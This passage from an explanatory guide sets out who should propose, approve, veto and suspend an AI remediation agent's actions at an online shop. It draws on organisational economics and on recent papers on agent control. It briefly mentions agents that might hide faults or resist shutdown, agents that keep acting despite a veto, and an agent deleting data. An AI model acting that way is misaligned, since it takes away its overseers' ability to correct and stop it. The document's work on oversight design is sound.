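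If Homeland Security ordered the developer to restrict access to the model while checkout was down, the agent would stop, even if all five parties at the shop wanted it to continue. The House bill would require the developer to notify affected users only where possible, so the SRE on call might learn of the order when the agent failed to respond. This is another reason for SREs to keep practising repairs by hand.

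The developer might instead have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, as Anadolu Agency describes. The agent would keep working, but perhaps with a model the shop had never tested in that role. Under its register, the shop reconsiders who approves rollbacks when the agent gets a new model, and it should also do so when the agent gets an older one. Whenever the model changes unexpectedly, the shop should therefore make the agent ask for approval even for actions it normally takes alone.

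A developer's switch would rarely help with the shop's own emergencies. A bad traffic shift loses the shop thousands of sales, far below the House bill's $100 million threshold for economic damage, and the developer may see nothing unusual in the agent's requests. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which helps businesses monitor agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible to implement today. He advises IT teams to control their own agents and keep outside agents from abusing their systems. To follow that advice, the shop has to give its SRE the right to suspend the agent over the agent owner's objection, because neither the federal bills nor California's proposal would grant that right.

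## How can the rights be divided so that they do not conflict?

Laws and official guidance leave most of these decisions to the company, so it has to divide them itself. Rights that seem sensible separately can still conflict. For example, the SRE may approve a rollback at 3 a.m. and the security team may refuse it while the service owner, who could tell them whose decision counts, is asleep.

### Economic theories of authority

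Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the result. They argue that when the people who initiate and implement decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give ratification and monitoring to other people. Auditors apply the same idea when they advise that whoever sends out bills shouldn't also record customers' payments.

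This theory fits the agent owner well, because the owner proposes and configures more autonomy for the agent, but the checkout service loses sales if the owner is wrong. The service owner should therefore ratify the proposal, and SREs should measure the results. When the agent rolls back a single change, it initiates and implements the rollback, and the on-call SRE ratifies it.

The theory fits the service owner less well, because the service owner is normally an employee. A bad outage may cost them a bonus, but the shop's shareholders bear most of the loss. The service owner's decisions therefore need a check, which is one reason for the chief executive to cap how long a disruption may last. The theory is also based on which organisations have survived competition, and companies haven't used agents in production long enough to learn much that way.

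Jensen and Meckling ask where in a company a decision right should sit. Moving it closer to the people with the relevant knowledge reduces losses from poor information, but increases losses from people pursuing their own aims. The best place is where moving it any closer would increase the second kind of loss by as much as it reduces the first. This supports letting the service owner set the autonomy level, because they can read the agent's test results in an afternoon, whereas the agent owner will always have a stake in those results.

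Choosing the approver is harder, because no one person knows everything needed to judge the 3 a.m. rollback. Jensen and Meckling point out that a fact can be easy to pass on and still not reach the person who needs it, because nobody knows beforehand that it will matter. The security team could have told the SRE about the patch in one sentence, but to be safe it would have had to explain every release, and the SRE would have forgotten most of it. One approver therefore isn't always enough, and some other people need a veto.

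*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal often does best to accept it, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority. In the paper's model, the boss independently works out the best option with probability *E*, the subordinate finds an option to recommend with probability *e*, and the subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the SRE must approve every repair but has a 20% chance of working out the best one, and the agent has a 90% chance of finding one to recommend, the agent's choice prevails 72% of the time.

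The boss's expected gain, before the cost of investigating, is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

where *B* is the value of the best option and *α* is the share of that value that the subordinate's choice delivers on average. Suppose the best repair would save 4,600 checkouts and the agent's choice delivers 80% of that. If the SRE investigated for long enough to raise *E* from 20% to 50%, the shop would save about 390 more checkouts on average. But in a full outage, two extra minutes of investigation would lose more than that. Approving the agent's plan without much thought can therefore be rational when time is short, and Aghion and Tirole also find that urgency makes rubber-stamping more likely.

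This calculation assumes that the agent's choice is better than doing nothing. A rollback that destroys orders isn't better than doing nothing, so an approver who can't rule out that outcome should refuse the rollback. The model also assumes that subordinates work harder when the boss is less likely to interfere, which may be true of the agent owner but isn't true of the agent.

All three theories concern people who respond to rewards and penalties, but AI agents don't respond in that way. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, doubts that giving an agent strong reasons to preserve itself would help, because the agent might then hide faults or resist shutdown. The theories are therefore a better guide to dividing rights among people than to controlling the agent. In the same work, a position paper without experiments, DeBardeleben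 recommends that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it.

### A decision-rights table for checkout

The table below shows one defensible way to divide the rights for the shop's remediation agent, though other companies could reasonably fill some cells differently. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence and concluded that the same arrangement can be healthy in one company and harmful in another. They hypothesise, but have not tested, that a mismatch between an agent's authority and the company's governance causes "either pathological risk or unnecessary friction".

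| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can veto | Who must be told | Who acts if the decider can't be reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable disruption | Agent owner | Service owner, within the chief executive's limit | SREs; owners of other affected services, for harm to their own | Security team | Nobody; the current limit stays |
| Access | Agent owner | Owner of the system the agent would reach | Security team | Checkout's service owner, SREs | Nobody; the agent gets no new access |
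| Single approvals | The agent | SRE on call, or the operations lead during an incident | Security team, if the action removes a security fix; owners of other affected services | Service owner, agent owner | The backup SRE, then the agent, for repairs approved in advance |
| Autonomy level | Agent owner | Service owner | SREs | Security team, owners of other affected services | Nobody; the current level stays until it expires |
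| Recovery standard | Service owner | SREs | Security team, on signs of an attack | Agent owner, incident commanders | Nobody; the existing standard applies |
| Suspension | Anyone, or monitoring software | Any one of the service owner, SRE on call, security team or agent owner, or the commander during an incident | Nobody | All the others | Any of the others, or an automatic halt |
| Reinstatement | Agent owner | Service owner | SREs; security team, if an attacker may be involved | Everyone who can suspend the agent | Nobody; the agent stays suspended |

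Jensen and Meckling consider central rules efficient when the centre has the relevant knowledge, or when the company would almost never want the forbidden act. A ban on reading card numbers meets the second condition, so the security team can impose it on every agent. Whether this agent may restart the stock database on a weekday depends on facts that the stock team knows best, so the stock team should decide that, even though the security team writes the access policy.

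An SRE should approve each rollback, even though the service owner's customers suffer if it fails. The service owner has already decided how much harm is acceptable, and the questions that remain at 3 a.m. are mostly technical. The SRE is already awake and better able to answer them.

SREs both approve repairs and set the recovery standard, so an SRE who approved a bad rollback has a motive to call it a success. Fama and Jensen wouldn't necessarily object to this arrangement, since they treat ratifying and monitoring as two parts of the same control. The shop can reduce the temptation by having the SREs set the standard before any incident and letting the service owner accept or reject the result of the repair.

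The agent owner knows the agent best but has no veto. They can still suspend the agent whenever they expect it to make a mistake. A more serious problem is that they may not report its faults. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's withholds information that would help the boss overrule them. An agent owner hoping for a promotion might similarly delay reporting that the agent has begun to misread a certain kind of log. The shop should require agent owners to report such faults.

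Most entries in the last column leave things as they are, because a delay in widening an agent's authority rarely does much harm, but a delayed repair can do a lot of harm during an outage. If neither SRE answers within five minutes, the agent may make a repair that the service owner has approved in advance for this situation and that the shop can reverse. For example, it may restart several instances but may not roll back to a version that could misread orders. Attackers could exploit this rule by keeping both SREs busy, so the list of approved repairs should be short.

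### A name in the table is not control

Naming an accountable person prevents nothing unless that person can change the outcome. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises companies to assign responsibility only where control exists. She distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from an effective gate, which connects the reviewer's decision to something that enforces it. If the SRE rejects a rollback in a chat message that the agent's software never checks, the SRE is only an adviser, whatever role the table lists.

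The shop can test each cell in a rehearsal copy of its systems. In these tests, the security team vetoes a harmless rollback, the stock team withdraws the agent's access, and the service owner lowers an autonomy level. If the agent continues despite any of these actions, the shop has to repair the control or move the responsibility to whoever has that control. The engineer whom Amazon blamed for Kiro's deletion may have lacked such control.

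Legal liability has a similar weakness. DeBardeleben argues that it will matter mainly in the review after an agent has acted, unless the company turns it into preventive controls beforehand.

### Rules for conflicting answers

When limits differ, the narrowest one applies. If the security policy lets the agent move 10% of traffic, the service owner allows 5% and the payments team accepts only 1%, the agent may move 1%. Software can apply this rule without anyone deciding whose limit matters most.

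An order to suspend an agent overrides an approval for it to act. If the SRE approves a rollback at 3:01 and the security team suspends the agent at 3:02, the agent stops, and an engineer finishes the rollback or reverses it. In the weekday outage that began with a bad traffic shift, this rule would have let the SRE suspend the agent first and hear the agent owner's case later. The shop needs exceptions only for agents that must run continuously.

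These two rules favour inaction, which can be harmful, so a named person must be able to break a deadlock within a set time. The commander could have five minutes during an incident, and the chief technology officer could have two working days at other times. According to Fama and Jensen, outside directors play a similar role in large companies by arbitrating when managers disagree. The chief technology officer is less independent than an outside director, since the SREs and the agent's team may both report to them. The chief executive should therefore settle disputes about any agent that the chief technology officer has championed.

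Whoever breaks the deadlock may overrule a refusal of one action, but may not widen the agent's access, raise its disruption limit or end its suspension. If the security team refuses the 3 a.m. rollback because it would remove the patch, the commander could order the rollback anyway and have engineers block the attackers' route another way. If no one decides in time, the agent does nothing and an engineer takes over the repair.

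Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, build something close to the first two rules into software. Their framework, AgentBound, consults three separate authorities before an agent acts:

- The permissions that someone has delegated to the agent.
- A set of rules that the agent's owner has written and signed.
- A description of what the action would do to the target system, including whether anyone could reverse it.

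Each authority answers "permit", "review" or "deny", and the most restrictive answer applies. All their conditions apply too, so if one authority requires a person's approval and another sets a spending cap, the agent must meet both. In the paper's example, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but the owner's rules require a review, so the agent must wait for a person to approve the launch.

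That approval meets only the requirement for a review and can't override a denial. The shop would want the same protection, so that an SRE who approves a restart of the stock database at 3 a.m. doesn't also give the agent access that the stock team has refused.

Unlike the shop's rules, AgentBound lets nobody override a denial. This works better for a payment that can wait until morning than for a broken checkout, where refusing every repair also does harm. Kaul and colleagues report no test results, and they leave arrangements among several organisations to future work.

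### What vetoes cost

Each veto adds another way to block a repair that the shop needs. Suppose four people must approve a sound repair, and each has a 90% chance of doing so within five minutes. If their answers are independent, the repair has only a 66% chance of going ahead in that time, compared with 90% if one person had to approve it.

More signatures may not catch more bad repairs either, because each person may assume that somebody else has checked. Aghion and Tirole show how this can happen when several bosses share the benefit of a good decision and each leaves the work to the others. If four people each independently catch 10% of bad repairs, together they catch about 34%, fewer than one careful approver who catches half. An agent owner in a hurry could make this worse by telling each approver that the others have no objection.

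Splitting authority among people with different aims may instead give each more reason to become informed. The shop should therefore give vetoes to people with different concerns and limit each veto to its holder's concern. The security team could refuse a rollback because it removes a patch, but not because the team would rather wait until morning. If only one rollback in ten needs a second person's agreement, about 89% of sound rollbacks go ahead within five minutes.

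### A central agent team or an owner in each service?

A large company also has to decide whether one central team should hold most of these rights or each service should hold its own. The best argument for a central team is that one model update can change the agents in every service at once. A team that watches all of them may notice a fault in one service before it reaches others. It can also maintain one list of agents and one stop control. People who understand agents well are probably scarce, which is another reason to put them on one team.

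Better information can make central control more practical. Jensen and Meckling give the example of Mrs. Fields, a cookie company whose headquarters got such detailed information from its stores that it could direct their work almost hour by hour. Agents can leave detailed logs, which might let a central team supervise them similarly.

The best argument for separate ownership is that many of the facts that make a repair dangerous are specific to one service. The checkout team is more likely than a central team to know that last night's release changed how the service stores orders. A central rule written without such knowledge would block good actions as well as bad ones, as when a ban on daytime traffic shifts prevents the shift that would end an outage. The central team also isn't accountable for the sales lost during that outage.

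Technology can also favour local decisions. The department store chain J.C. Penney installed a television system that let its buyers in New York show goods to local managers, who then chose stock to suit their customers. Similarly, a central agent team could send test results to each service owner and let them choose the agent's autonomy level.

How to divide the rights depends partly on why agents fail. A central team is better placed to catch a faulty model, while a service's own team is better placed to catch a repair that ignores local circumstances. We can't tell from theory which failure is more common. A reasonable compromise is for the central team to own the agents, their identities, their logs and the prohibitions that apply everywhere, while each service's team decides on tolerable disruption, autonomy and approvals. Service owners would then have to learn about an agent that another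 team runs, which some will probably neglect to do.

### When one person holds every role

Suppose the shop consists of a founder and a part-time assistant. Fama and Jensen consider combining the rights efficient when one person has the relevant knowledge and bears most of the losses. The founder meets both conditions and gains nothing from promoting an agent that loses the shop money.

But separating the rights also catches honest mistakes, which the founder can still make. At PocketOS, for example, the mistake was overlooking what a token allowed. Software and delays can replace some of the missing second opinions. The founder could deny the agent permission to delete data, keep backups with another provider, and have any increase in autonomy take effect only the next morning. The assistant should also know how to suspend the agent.

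Some small organisations should still divide the rights. The manager of a small charity doesn't bear the loss when its donation page fails, so a trustee could approve any increase in the autonomy of the charity's AI agent. Fama and Jensen also expect a small company with outside investors to separate control over important decisions. Differences in knowledge are another reason to divide the rights. If one engineer in a five-person firm understands payments and another understands the database, neither should decide alone what an agent may do to both.

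### One agent for fifty services

Each service owner's limit on the agent should cover only their own service. If fifty services share one agent, applying the narrowest limit everywhere would let the most cautious owner restrict it for everyone. A service owner who suspends the agent should likewise stop it only on their own service, while the SRE on call, the security team, the agent owner and the incident commander can stop it everywhere.

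Setting a separate limit for each service does not control the total number of failures. If every service is as large as checkout and allows 1,000 failures a month, one faulty model update could cause 50,000 failures without exceeding any owner's limit. The chief executive would need to set a lower limit on the total. The agent owner should also try each update on a few services first.

If the agent needs two approvals a day for each service, a single approver would receive 100 requests in an eight-hour day, leaving less than five minutes for each. That approver would probably lose real authority over most of them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, some overload is good for a company because subordinates show more initiative when the boss is too busy to interfere. An AI agent doesn't need this encouragement, so this benefit is not a reason to have a single approver. Each service's own SRE should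 approve repairs to that service, and a central approver should handle only repairs that affect several services.

### An agent run by a vendor

When a vendor runs the agent, the people who know it best work for another company. They should be able to propose changes and stop the agent, but not widen its access or autonomy in the shop's systems. The shop should name one of its own employees as agent owner and give that person the means to restrict or disconnect the agent.

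The vendor may still have much of the authority in practice. If the shop can't inspect a new model, its service owner will have little basis for refusing an upgrade that the vendor recommends. The contract should require notice before each model change and let the shop keep the old version while it tests the new one. A small customer may not be able to negotiate those terms, but it can make the agent ask for approval after every update.

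### Agents that delegate to agents

When one agent passes work to another, the first agent's owner should be responsible for the instruction, and the second agent's owner for how their agent carried it out. Any failures should count against the first agent's allowance. Otherwise, the first agent could cause ten times as much disruption by dividing a repair among ten other agents.

Kaul and colleagues propose two levels of delegation for agents that run repeatedly. The service owner signs a long-lived grant, which can't be used on its own to carry out any action. At the start of each run, software uses the grant to issue a short-lived permission that is no broader than the grant and is tied to the owner's latest rules. If the owner tightens the rules on Monday night, Tuesday's run will follow them without a new grant. A run already in progress keeps the rules it started with, so its permission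 should expire quickly.

A handover can also leave two agents acting as if they are in charge of the same repair. Suppose the remediation agent stops responding halfway through a rollback, a second agent takes over, and the first one then recovers and continues. As Jarmak explains, the first agent may be working correctly from the information it has, which doesn't include the handover. The system it is trying to modify must therefore check which agent currently has authority and reject the first agent's request. The second agent's request should still go through the normal checks, because its plan could be wrong.

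The second agent could also refuse to continue a rollback that it judges unsafe, but its agreement to continue shouldn't replace the approval of the SRE on call.
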